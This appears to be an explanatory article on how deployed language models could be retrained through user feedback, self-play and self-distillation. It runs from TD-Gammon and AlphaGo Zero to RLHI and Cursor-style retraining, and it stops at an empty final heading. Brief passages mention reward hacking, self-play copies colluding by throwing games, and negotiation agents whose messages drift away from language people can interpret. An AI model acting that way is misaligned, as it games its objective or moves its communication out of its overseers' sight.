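# How deployed AI systems could improve themselves through user feedback, self-play and self-critique

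## Self-play in games and what language models lack

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text, its context, and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections. Developers set the weights during training and normally leave them fixed between releases. A chat assistant may have millions of users, and their conversations do not by themselves change its weights. Developers could, however, use those conversations for further training, along with problems, answers and criticism that the model writes when no user is present. How far a deployed system could improve itself this way, if at all, is an open question.

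Self-play is older than language models. Programs for backgammon, Go and chess reached or passed the level of the best human players largely by playing against themselves, and much of the present hope that language models can improve themselves comes from that success. But board games have several properties that help self-play and that most conversation lacks.

### Weights, rewards and memory

These programs are trained by reinforcement learning. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a learner that observes an input, produces an output and receives a reward signal, a single number that indicates how good the output was. Training changes the weights to increase that number. Reinforcement learning only needs someone or something to score the attempts, whereas supervised learning, the more common method when Tesauro wrote, needs a teacher to supply the correct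 output for every input. However, the score often comes only after a long series of choices, and the learner has to work out which of them were responsible for it.

The training changes a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in a given context. In Go the context is the board and the outputs are moves. For a language model the context is the conversation so far and the outputs are possible replies. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one current recipe for language models, which samples a group of replies to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. With scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the two good replies come out at +1 and the two bad ones at −1, and the update makes the good ones more probable and the bad ones less so. Training signals of this kind need a mixture of success and failure, because if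 all four replies earn the same score, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and developers save the weights at intervals as checkpoints. Data is on-policy when it comes from the same checkpoint that is being trained. This matters because on-policy data contains the mistakes the model makes now. Logs from a deployed product stop being on-policy as soon as training changes the weights, because they contain the mistakes of an older model.

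Many assistants also save notes about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. This may well improve the answers, but it leaves the weights unchanged, and self-improvement in the stronger sense requires changing them. If the notes are deleted, the old behaviour returns. Notes also help only the user or project they belong to, while a change of weights reaches everyone who uses the model. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction about "harness engineering", which means building tools and self-correction routines around a model. It changes no weights, so its gains stay tied to each hand-built harness.

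### From TD-Gammon to AlphaGo Zero

The forerunner was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s. Its network looked at a position and estimated the expected outcome of the game. After each roll of the dice it scored every legal move and played the one with the best estimate, for both sides. The learning rule, temporal difference learning, shifted each estimate towards the one that followed it a move later:

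w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σₖ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), with k running from 1 to t

Here w stands for the weights, Y(t) for the estimate at move t, ∇Y(k) for the direction of weight change that raises the estimate at move k, and α for the step size. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back a change between successive estimates corrects earlier ones. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1), so information about who won passes back to the estimates for earlier positions.

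Tesauro started TD-Gammon from random weights. Its first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal human play. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board played as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from the games of human experts. Tesauro added hand-designed features and a shallow search to later versions, so they no longer relied on self-play alone. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. The program's analysis also led top players to abandon an opening move that almost all of them had favoured for 30 years.

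Go took much longer. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, began its training with the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that began with random weights and the rules. Its network takes a board position s and returns p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of who will win. The network is trained in a repeating loop.

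1. **Search improves on the network's move.** In each position the program runs 1,600 simulations, about 0.4 seconds' work. Every simulation walks forward from the current board, choosing at each step the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has already reached through that move. U is a bonus, proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's own probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. At a position new to the search the network gives its evaluation, and the averages along the path change accordingly. The visit counts at the end yield a fresh set of move probabilities, π. Because π rests on looking ahead, it usually favours much stronger moves than p does.

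2. **The result labels every position.** The program picks moves from π for both sides until the game is over and the rules give a winner. It stores each position together with π and with z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

3. **The network trains on both.** Gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly nudges the weights θ in the direction that reduces an error, works on this loss function:

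 l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the forecast v was wrong. For example, a forecast of 0.2 in a game that the player won adds 0.64 to the loss. The second term shrinks as the network's probabilities approach those of the search, so training raises the probability of a move to which the search gives 70% and the network 10%. The last term, with c at 0.0001, discourages large weights, which prevents the network from memorising its data.

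4. **The new network plays on.** Every 1,000 training steps produce a checkpoint, which plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them it takes over and generates the next games, in batches of 25,000. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to copy.

In DeepMind's announcement of *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe the program as its own teacher, improving slightly with each iteration. The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program had passed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had used human data and had won all 60 of its games against top professionals.

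AlphaGo Zero's network improved by imitating its own search, which gave it a much stronger player to learn from at every step without human input. In the 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055, slightly below the first published AlphaGo at 3,144. Search therefore added more than 2,000 points, on a scale where a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. These ratings were measured at five seconds per move, and the margin may have been smaller with the shorter searches used in training.

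The Go team also trained a network of the same design on human expert moves. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same loop to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate training run for each. AlphaZero dropped the 55% test and continually updated a single network, always using the latest weights to generate the next games. This brings the data close to on-policy, whereas AlphaGo Zero had sampled from its most recent 500,000 games, some of them played by older checkpoints. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, though the hours are a slightly misleading measure of effort because 5,000 specialised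 processors generated games while only 64 trained the networks. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo, the leading shogi program, and it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 to 40. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that generality and strength could go together.

### What the games supplied

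Self-play in games relies first on exact rules, because the search depends on them. AlphaGo Zero had perfect knowledge of which moves were legal and what position each would lead to, and a limit of 722 moves guaranteed that every game ended. Human scoring conventions are not well defined if play stops before the boundaries of territory are clear, so the team trained it with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a formal rule that a program can apply to any final board. Exact rules also let a program simulate as many games as its computing power allows. Tesauro had already warned that robotics and financial trading might lack this advantage. A trader, for example, may have only a fixed stock of past prices.

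The rules also determine the result automatically and without error. The reward measures winning, which is the aim of the game, so there is no room for reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure. But the signal is crude. A blunder in a game that the player goes on to win is labelled +1, like every other move on that side, and only training on many games corrects the error.

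Self-play also gives a system an opponent of matching strength at every stage, because it plays against a copy of itself, which wins about half the time. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns little from the results, for the same reason that a group of replies with identical scores provides no training signal.

But a copy has the same blind spots as the original. Pollack and Blair, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, describe how a program that plays itself can settle into a "mediocre stable state", repeating the same kind of game and never meeting the positions in which a different opponent would beat it. The two sides may even collude by taking turns to throw games. Pollack and Blair trained a fairly competent backgammon player by a much cruder method than TD-Gammon's, adding random noise to the weights and moving towards the altered version when it won. They concluded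 that much of TD-Gammon's success was due to backgammon itself. They did not claim to match Tesauro's best program, so their evidence for this is suggestive at most. The danger they describe is real, and Tesauro cites cases of it in checkers and Go. Backgammon's dice push play into unfamiliar positions. Go has no dice, so AlphaGo Zero's designers added randomness to the choice of the first 30 moves and to the probabilities from which each search starts.

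The last condition is the structure of the game. Go, chess and backgammon are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Write u(x, y) for the average payoff to player 1 when player 1 follows strategy x and player 2 follows y; player 2 then receives −u(x, y). Suppose that self-play arrives at an equilibrium (x\*, y\*), a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Player 2 could only gain at player 1's expense, and so

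u(x\*, y) ≥ u(x\*, y\*) for every y.

The equilibrium strategy x\* earns at least the equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the opponent does. In a balanced game that payoff is zero, so x\* does not lose on average to any opponent, including ones that never appeared in training. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) gives this as the reason self-play is sound in such games. A system that learns to beat itself therefore tends towards good play in general.

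Self-play does not guarantee improvement. A learner that trains only to beat its latest version can go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every move loses to another. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) point out in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that the theoretical guarantees for self-play hold for certain types of zero-sum game and assume sufficient model capacity and computing power. AlphaGo Zero's smooth improvement, without the oscillations that earlier work had led people to expect, was an experimental finding.

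Now let both players receive the same payoff u, as partners do. Player 2 still cannot gain by switching, but any gain for player 2 would be a gain for player 1 too, and the inequality turns round:

u(x\*, y) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) for every y.

The result with the training partner is now a ceiling rather than a floor, so no new partner will do better with x\* and some may do far worse. In a coordination game from *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), one player has learned in self-play to choose *a* and another to choose *b*. Each does well with a partner who has learned the same choice, but they fail with each other. Self-play in cooperative games can also stop at an inefficient equilibrium, as *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) notes, so even copies that trained together may do worse than they could.

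More computing power does not remove the difficulty. A complex cooperative task allows any number of conventions, and people use only a few of them. According to the 2022 paper on Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, a program that learned from scratch to cooperate through free-form messages would almost certainly not end up using English. Starting from human data helps, but a program can lose human conventions during later self-play. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) compared an agent that had learned from human games with one that then trained further by self-play. The first had learned to coordinate support for other players' units, but this skill appeared to deteriorate in the second. Liao and colleagues cite earlier negotiation programs whose messages similarly drifted away from language that people could interpret.

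Many of the tasks people give a language model are even less like Go, because they have no fixed payoff. An equilibrium is defined in terms of payoffs, and without payoffs "beating oneself" has no definite meaning.

### A hard letter

Suppose a woman asks a chat assistant to help her write to her brother, whom she has not spoken to in six years. Any text is a legal move. No program can compute how her brother will respond, so the assistant cannot search through 1,600 possible letters and see how each one turns out. It can write several drafts and choose one, but the choice depends on a model's rating of the drafts, and there is no equivalent of a game's final board to correct that rating.

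Whether the letter was a good one depends on what happens between the user and her brother, perhaps months later, and the assistant will probably never find out. It may see her reaction to the draft, but she might be delighted with a letter that puts all the blame on her brother even if it is the wrong one to send. She also sends the letter only once, so there is no way to average out errors over repeated attempts, as AlphaGo Zero could over millions of games.

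A second copy of the model could play the brother. It could reply to many drafts at little cost, but it would read the letter with the same assumptions that went into writing it. Unlike a game, this task also has no opponent to defeat. The assistant is supposed to help her, and the letter has to work for a particular man with his own memories and habits of speech. Two copies training together might settle on a style of apology that both rate highly but that he would hate.

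Other requests are much closer to a game. If she had asked for a computer program, the assistant could have run it against tests, and a proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof written in a formal language. Such checks are verifiers, meaning that their results do not depend on a model's opinion. A model that scores output without that guarantee is a judge. Self-play is attractive for language models because, as Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, "in principle, nothing bounds their learning", though they add that existing methods plateau in practice. Developers and researchers have tried four loops that replace the missing conditions in different ways.

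When a system learns from users, they are the ones who judge its outputs. The developer collects their ratings, corrections and other reactions and turns these into training data for a later checkpoint.

In self-critique, the model judges its own answers, and its judgement is used either to revise an answer or to train the weights. This judgement has the same role as the scoring rules in Go.

In self-play on problems, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. One model can take both roles. The proposer replaces the well-matched opponent in games by trying to write tasks that the solver can complete only some of the time. Where the subject allows it, a verifier checks whether the solver succeeded.

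Two copies of a model can negotiate, argue or play a game through conversation, and training then reinforces the behaviour that led to good outcomes. This is the method most similar to AlphaGo Zero's training loop, except that the moves are sentences and the players may need to cooperate.

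## How user reactions become training data

The woman writing to her brother will probably never tell the assistant how he took the letter, but she does react to the draft. She may click thumbs-down, ask for a gentler opening, delete a paragraph or close the window. To train on these reactions, a developer has to decide what each one is evidence of, and then how it should change the model's weights.

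### What each signal can reveal

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rating (thumbs or stars) | Whether the user liked the answer as a whole | Which part was good or bad, and whether the answer was correct |
| Follow-up message | What was wrong or missing, in the user's own words | Whether the message is about the answer at all |
| Request to redo | That the answer did not suffice | What a better one would contain |
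| Edit kept or deleted | Which passages the user was willing to use | Why: a deleted line may be false, clumsy or merely unnecessary |
| Return visit | That the product was worth using again | Which of many earlier answers deserves the credit |

A rating is easy to use because it is already a number, but that number covers the whole answer. Edits are more specific. If a user deletes the paragraph that blames her brother and sends the rest, she has marked the part that did not help, and she did so for her own purposes rather than to instruct a model. The code editor Cursor already retrains its models on what its users do. Return visits come closest to measuring lasting usefulness, but they don't show which answers mattered, since a user who comes back in March may have read forty in February. People also return because an earlier answer failed.

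Researchers have worked mostly with follow-up messages, probably because public collections of conversations preserve them. One collection, WildChat, holds over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Jin, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort WildChat's user messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). About 27% open a conversation and 40% make a new request. Another 26.5% retry the same task with some feedback, 4.8% retry it without any, and 1.25% express praise or satisfaction. Among follow-ups alone, over a third contain feedback and fewer than 2% contain praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages are retries with feedback. Jin and colleagues attribute the scarcity of praise to satisfied users often just leaving, so a text log holds much more evidence about failures than about successes.

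These categories are less precise than the percentages make them seem. One user asked for 20 summer-camp themes and then wrote "give me 20 more make them creative". GPT-4o classified the second message as feedback, although someone who liked the first 20 could have written the same thing. Another user asked for a 2,000-word essay and later complained "i said 2000 + word", although the original request had not said "or more".

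Politeness also makes user reactions hard to interpret. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained a small model to read a user's reaction and label it exactly right, acceptable, partly wrong, wrong or unclear. The first version learned from 45,514 labelled reactions but still took "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" for full praise, with confidence above 0.9. The third version first checks whether the user gave a clear verdict, and discards the reaction if not. Even a model that interpreted every reaction correctly would be limited, because a reaction "carries no information the user did not have", and users can be wrong about what a good answer is.

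### Rewriting the answer that failed

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). First, a language model reads one user's earlier messages and writes a persona, a summary of up to five points. The persona might record that the user likes statistics and short paragraphs. RLHI then uses the conversations in two ways.

User-guided rewrites use the follow-ups that contain feedback. The model receives its earlier answer and the user's next message, then writes a revised answer. It is instructed to keep the length similar unless the user asked for more, to stay within safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, and not to mention the feedback. The two answers form a pair, with the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. A reward model, a network that scores answers, then compares the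 two, and the developer discards the pair if the rewrite scores lower.

Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For each pair it tries to increase

log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺|x,p) / π_ref(y⁺|x,p)) − log (π(y⁻|x,p) / π_ref(y⁻|x,p)) ] )

Here x is the conversation, p is the persona, y⁺ is the rewrite and y⁻ is the original answer. The policy in training is π, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the objective responds to the value in square brackets. If training has doubled the probability of the rewrite and halved that of the original, that value is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. The persona appears in every term, so the model learns to prefer the rewrite for users who fit that persona.

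Many requests never receive a useful follow-up, and for these Jin and colleagues use the user's persona as part of the reward. The model writes 64 candidate answers, and the reward model scores each one using the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the preferred and rejected answers. A user's history therefore affects which answer is preferred, even when the user never reacted to this request.

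The main test used 100 WildChat users with long histories and held back each user's last five conversations. OpenAI's o3 then judged each new answer against ChatGPT's original answer. All the trained models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won without the persona in its context.

| Training | Personalisation | Instruction-following | Overall |
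|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Reward without the user's history | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Reward conditioned on the user's history | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

Both methods beat their controls, but most of the improvement also appeared in the controls. Guided rewrites gained 19.5 points overall, compared with 13.8 for rewrites made without any feedback. Conditioning the reward on the user's history added 8.3 points in personalisation but only 3.4 overall. The user's history made little difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has no users and so offers little to personalise. This benchmark uses a model judge to compare answers to general requests and corrects for their length. From a starting point of 20.9%, the score rose to 77.9% with the history-based reward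 and 77.0% with the generic one.

Much of the benefit probably comes from the reward model. When Jin and colleagues skipped the filtering of rewrites, the overall gain in the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Raw follow-ups were evidently too noisy to train on directly, at least with this method. In a smaller test, ten people each compared 50 answers and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

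Jin and colleagues also tried the method on mathematics. They had no logs of real users working through hard problems, so they took 10,000 faulty solutions and wrote simulated user complaints that identified the first wrong step but not how to fix it. Training on the solutions rewritten in response raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's outputs in their main experiment, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones written by Llama. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a user's complaint about ChatGPT's essay was now paired with Llama's essay, which may not have had the same fault. The training data was also fixed in advance. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations, but they did not build one.

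### Learning from hindsight

Rewriting an answer takes extra computation and may change parts that the user had no complaint about. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the rewrite. It relies on the model's ability, in many cases, to correct itself after reading the user's complaint. The method is a form of self-distillation, which trains a model to do without extra context what it already does with it. Here, the extra context is the user's next message.

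Suppose the conversation so far is x, the assistant's answer is y, and the user's follow-up is o. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The method runs the model over the same answer twice, once with x alone and once with o added to the prompt as a "future user message" that should guide the answer. Each token then receives an advantage, a number that determines how training will change its probability:

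Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

A token's advantage is positive if the follow-up makes the token more probable and negative if it makes the token less probable. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO as the answer. The assistant replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

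| Token | Probability without the follow-up | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.37 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.15 |

With these numbers, the comma accounts for most of the negative advantage, at about −2.5, because the answer continued there past the single word. Something has to follow the comma, so "water" is nearly as probable as before. Training multiplies each token's advantage by the direction of weight change that makes that token more probable, then adds up the results. After this update, the model is more likely to stop after the first word when someone asks for YES or NO.

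Unlike reinforcement learning on groups of replies, self-distillation needs only one reply and no score, and it can reward one token of an answer while penalising the next. It also has some protection against irrelevant messages. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27\*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout the reply, since the question was irrelevant to how to write the email.

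The type of feedback affects how precisely the training signal targets the model's mistakes. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) compared several types on reasoning problems. Criticism that followed the model's own steps concentrated the signal on tokens near the error. A complete reference solution spread it over more tokens, because a correct solution can differ in wording from the model's attempt even at steps where both are right. A user who points out a dropped minus sign in line three may therefore provide a more useful signal than one who pastes in the whole solution.

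Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification. They assume that users choose messages according to a hidden reward, and that the model treats the follow-up as Bayesian evidence about the answer:

p(y | x, o) ∝ p(y | x) · p(o | x, y)

Under these assumptions, the advantage of a whole answer equals, on average, the user's reward for it minus a normalising term, so training on the advantage would implicitly serve the user's preferences. The paper calls the assumptions idealised, and the second is doubtful even as an approximation. The complaint "I said YES or NO only" is most likely to follow an answer that broke the instruction. By Bayes' rule, reading the complaint should make such an answer more probable, which is the opposite of what the method needs. The method works because the model is prompted to use the message as guidance and has learned to follow instructions.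 Evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

The main experiment used WildFeedback, a selection from WildChat that favours conversations containing feedback. About 14,000 WildFeedback conversations had at least one follow-up, yielding around 50,000 examples of a context, an answer and a reaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four open models, including two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, on these examples.

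| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B before → after | Qwen3-8B before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

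The larger model improved on all five measures. The smaller one gained 8.2 points on general requests but lost 1.2 in mathematics and coding. Two Olmo 3 models mostly gained a point or less. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method depends on how well the model can interpret the follow-up, so a weak model produces a weak training signal. Results also depended on which conversations were used, though less than in RLHI. On a random sample from WildChat, Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 in mathematics and coding.

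However, the users were reacting to answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not from the Qwen models being trained. The data was therefore off-policy, meaning that the Qwen models learned from other models' mistakes. A proper statistical correction would need the probabilities that the GPT models gave to each token, which the logs do not contain. The improved Qwen models were also never deployed to collect new feedback. The experiment is good evidence that follow-up messages contain a usable training signal, but it did not test a full cycle of deployment, feedback and retraining.

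As a check, the team also trained Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the logged answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains from training on users' reactions cannot have come from copying GPT's style.

### Writing down what experience taught

When a deployed model runs a program or operates a website, error messages and changed screens, as well as users' reactions, indicate how its actions turned out. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft, proposes a four-step loop for training on records of such feedback.

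1. **Collect.** The deployed model acts in the user's environment and records its actions together with the text that came back.
2. **Extract.** The model reads the records one after another and writes down general lessons. Each time it also sees the lessons it has already written and adds new ones to the list.
3. **Distil.** A frozen copy of the model, with the lessons in its context, serves as the teacher. The model in training does not see the lessons. It writes its own replies to situations from the records, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's.
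4. **Redeploy.** The updated model goes back to the environment and collects new records for the next round.

The distillation step works much as it does with follow-up messages, except that a list of lessons replaces one user's next message. It also uses saved notes to update the model's weights. This removes a practical limit, because a growing list of notes eventually fills the context, and the benefit of adding more notes levels off.

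Dong and colleagues tested the loop on two text-based puzzles. In Frozen Lake the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes, and in Sokoban the player pushes a box onto a target. They removed the rules from the prompts, so the model had to work them out from the results of its moves. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at first solved 7.5% of the Sokoban maps. It solved 10.9% with its raw game records in the context, but only 7.8% after training on those records. It solved 18.2% with lessons it had written from the records in the context, and 21.4% after training on the lessons. The records evidently contained useful information, but the model could not learn it through training until it had summarised them.

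The lessons also worked better when they came from the learner's own games. On Frozen Lake, the smallest model went from 7.3% to 31.1% after training on lessons it had extracted itself, but only to 22.7% with lessons from a model more than twice its size. A stronger player may recommend strategies that a weaker one cannot carry out. This suggests that a model would also learn more from user reactions to its own answers than from logged reactions to answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

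In its main experiment, this method came closest of the three to a closed loop, since each round used records from the latest model. Scores rose over successive rounds. Performance on IFEval, a benchmark unrelated to the puzzles, stayed close to its original level, while it fell for a version that imitated the teacher's replies. But the experiment had no human users. The model played thousands of games and received reliable feedback on whether a move had hit a wall, fallen into a hole or reached the goal. These are roughly the conditions that made self-play work in board games.

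### Whose correction should bind everyone

In Frozen Lake, every map obeys the same rules, so a lesson from one game is valid in all the others. Dong and colleagues use a prompt to request lessons that apply beyond the current map. Users, however, differ in what they want. Jin and colleagues examined 5,000 WildChat users and found that 49.9% preferred long, informative answers while 36.0% preferred concise ones. If a developer trains shared weights on "make it shorter", the change may please the user who wrote that and annoy half of the others.

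One solution is to update each user's assistant separately, so that one person's reactions don't change anyone else's assistant. Kongsilp's study takes this furthest, with a small model on the user's own device. The main weights stay frozen, and each night the device trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, on that day's successes. But one person supplies few training examples, and this mattered even in simulation. With the most careful method of interpreting reactions, most of the simulated assistants did well for two weeks and then slowly declined, although their training examples remained clean.

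Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested personal updates, and here the model did learn from reactions to its own answers. A simulated user wanted concise, casual replies suitable for beginners. The updated Qwen3-4B beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in more than 95% after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference, the model adapted. The speed is impressive, but another Qwen3 model played both the user and the judge, and as judge it was told to ignore factual correctness. The simulated user also commented only on style, whereas real people correct facts too and do not react to every answer.

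A second solution keeps the weights general and puts the personal information in the context, as RLHI does with its personas. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) applies this idea to learning from hindsight. The system maintains a list of hypotheses about what a user prefers and gives it to both the teacher and the student, but it gives the user's next message only to the teacher. The student learns to turn known preferences into suitable answers, so it has less need to store one person's tastes in weights that serve every user.

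An advantage of shared updates is that mistakes and blind spots common to many users show up quickly. Jin and colleagues compared training data from 1,268 users, who had a few interactions each, to the same amount of data from ten users. The larger group's data produced the better model. Ideally, a developer would share the corrections that hold for everyone and keep the others local, which requires telling the two apart.

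In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (August 2026), Li, Pan and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Tencent propose a method that tries to do this. They first have a model split each user message into separate points, and then ask how each point relates to the original task. Let V(x) be the set of answers that fully satisfy request x, and let V(x; c) be the subset that also satisfies point c.

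- If V(x; c) = V(x), every fully valid answer already satisfies the point. The user has named a real requirement, and the method labels it Fix.
- If V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty, some valid answers satisfy the point and others do not. The user has expressed an optional preference, which becomes Spec.
- If the point is ambiguous, contradicts the task or asks for something else, it becomes Null, and the model learns nothing from it.

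Suppose the woman had asked for a one-page letter to her brother and received a two-page draft. She replies that it is too long, asks for a mention of the boat they built as children, and asks what the postage to Canada is. The complaint about length is a Fix, because her original request specified one page. The request to mention the boat is a Spec, because a good letter could leave it out, and the question about postage is a Null.

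Two adapters then learn from different parts of the feedback. The Generalist changes the assistant's default behaviour. It trains only on the Fix points, by self-distillation with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The Specialist reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a small change. Its training examples come from the Spec points, but its input never includes them, so it has to learn to tell from the request and the answer when such a change is appropriate.

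Few corrections passed the test for universal use. In a sample of 15,000 real interactions, the Qwen3-8B version labelled 19.4% of the points as Fix, 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, self-distillation from the whole message, would let all of these influence the model's default behaviour. On MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback, that method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49.2 to 49.6, while the selective method raised it to 55.9. Ministral3-14B's score rose from 49.8 to 53.2 with selection and fell to 48.7 without it.

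When Li and colleagues also sent Spec points through the Generalist, Ministral's score fell from 53.2 to 51.1. Leaving out the Spec points gave 51.4, so turning optional preferences into defaults was no better than ignoring them, at least on this benchmark. The Specialist also needed training examples in which the right decision was to do nothing. Without them, it interfered with answers that already met their instructions, and accuracy on IFEval fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

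Gains from real conversations were smaller. Ministral improved by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but by only about one point on held-out requests from the same source as its training data. Li and colleagues found that real users' feedback was less often usable, which likely explains the smaller gains. They counted a message as fully usable if it was relevant to the answer, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. By this standard, 97.0% of the simulated feedback was usable, compared with 50.4% of the feedback from real users. Experiments with simulated users, including Li and colleagues' two-round online test, therefore probably overstate what a deployed product could learn from the same number of messages.

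The method determines which tasks a correction applies to, but not which users. The Specialist receives the request and the answer but no information about the user, and its instructions forbid it to assume preferences it cannot observe. Two users who send the same request and receive the same first answer will therefore get the same refinement, even if one of them has repeatedly asked for shorter replies.

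## Products that retrain on their own users

None of the experiments on follow-up messages gave the improved model back to real users and then trained it on their new reactions. A few companies have done this, or parts of it, with products in daily use. The company behind the code editor Cursor has described an unusually fast version. In 2026 it could release a new checkpoint of its coding model every five hours, each trained on users' responses to the previous one.

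### Earlier chatbots that learned after release

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) tried the idea on a small scale in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*. Their "self-feeding chatbot" estimated how satisfied its partner was with the conversation. When the estimate was high, it saved the partner's next message as an example to imitate. When the estimate was low, it asked what it should have said and saved the answer as feedback. Retraining on this material made the chatbot better at picking a suitable reply, even though it had already learned from about 131,000 examples of human conversation. But its partners were paid crowd workers, who had little reason to mislead it.

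Meta opened a chatbot to the American public in August 2022, and Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) described its design in *BlenderBot 3*. Users could rate each reply, and Meta planned to train later versions on conversations that users agreed to share. Public users are less cooperative than crowd workers, and some tried to provoke toxic replies. In its follow-up, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Meta therefore trained a new version on the conversations, using methods to ignore people who were trying to trick the model. Human evaluators preferred the new version to the original.

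*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai, a companion chatbot platform, trained a reward model on engagement labels derived automatically from user behavior. The chatbot generated several candidate replies, and the system discarded those the reward model scored low. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The language model's weights stayed the same, so the gain came from better selection of replies. Irvine and colleagues left for future work a full loop in which new conversations would retrain both models in turn.

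### Meta's Love reactions

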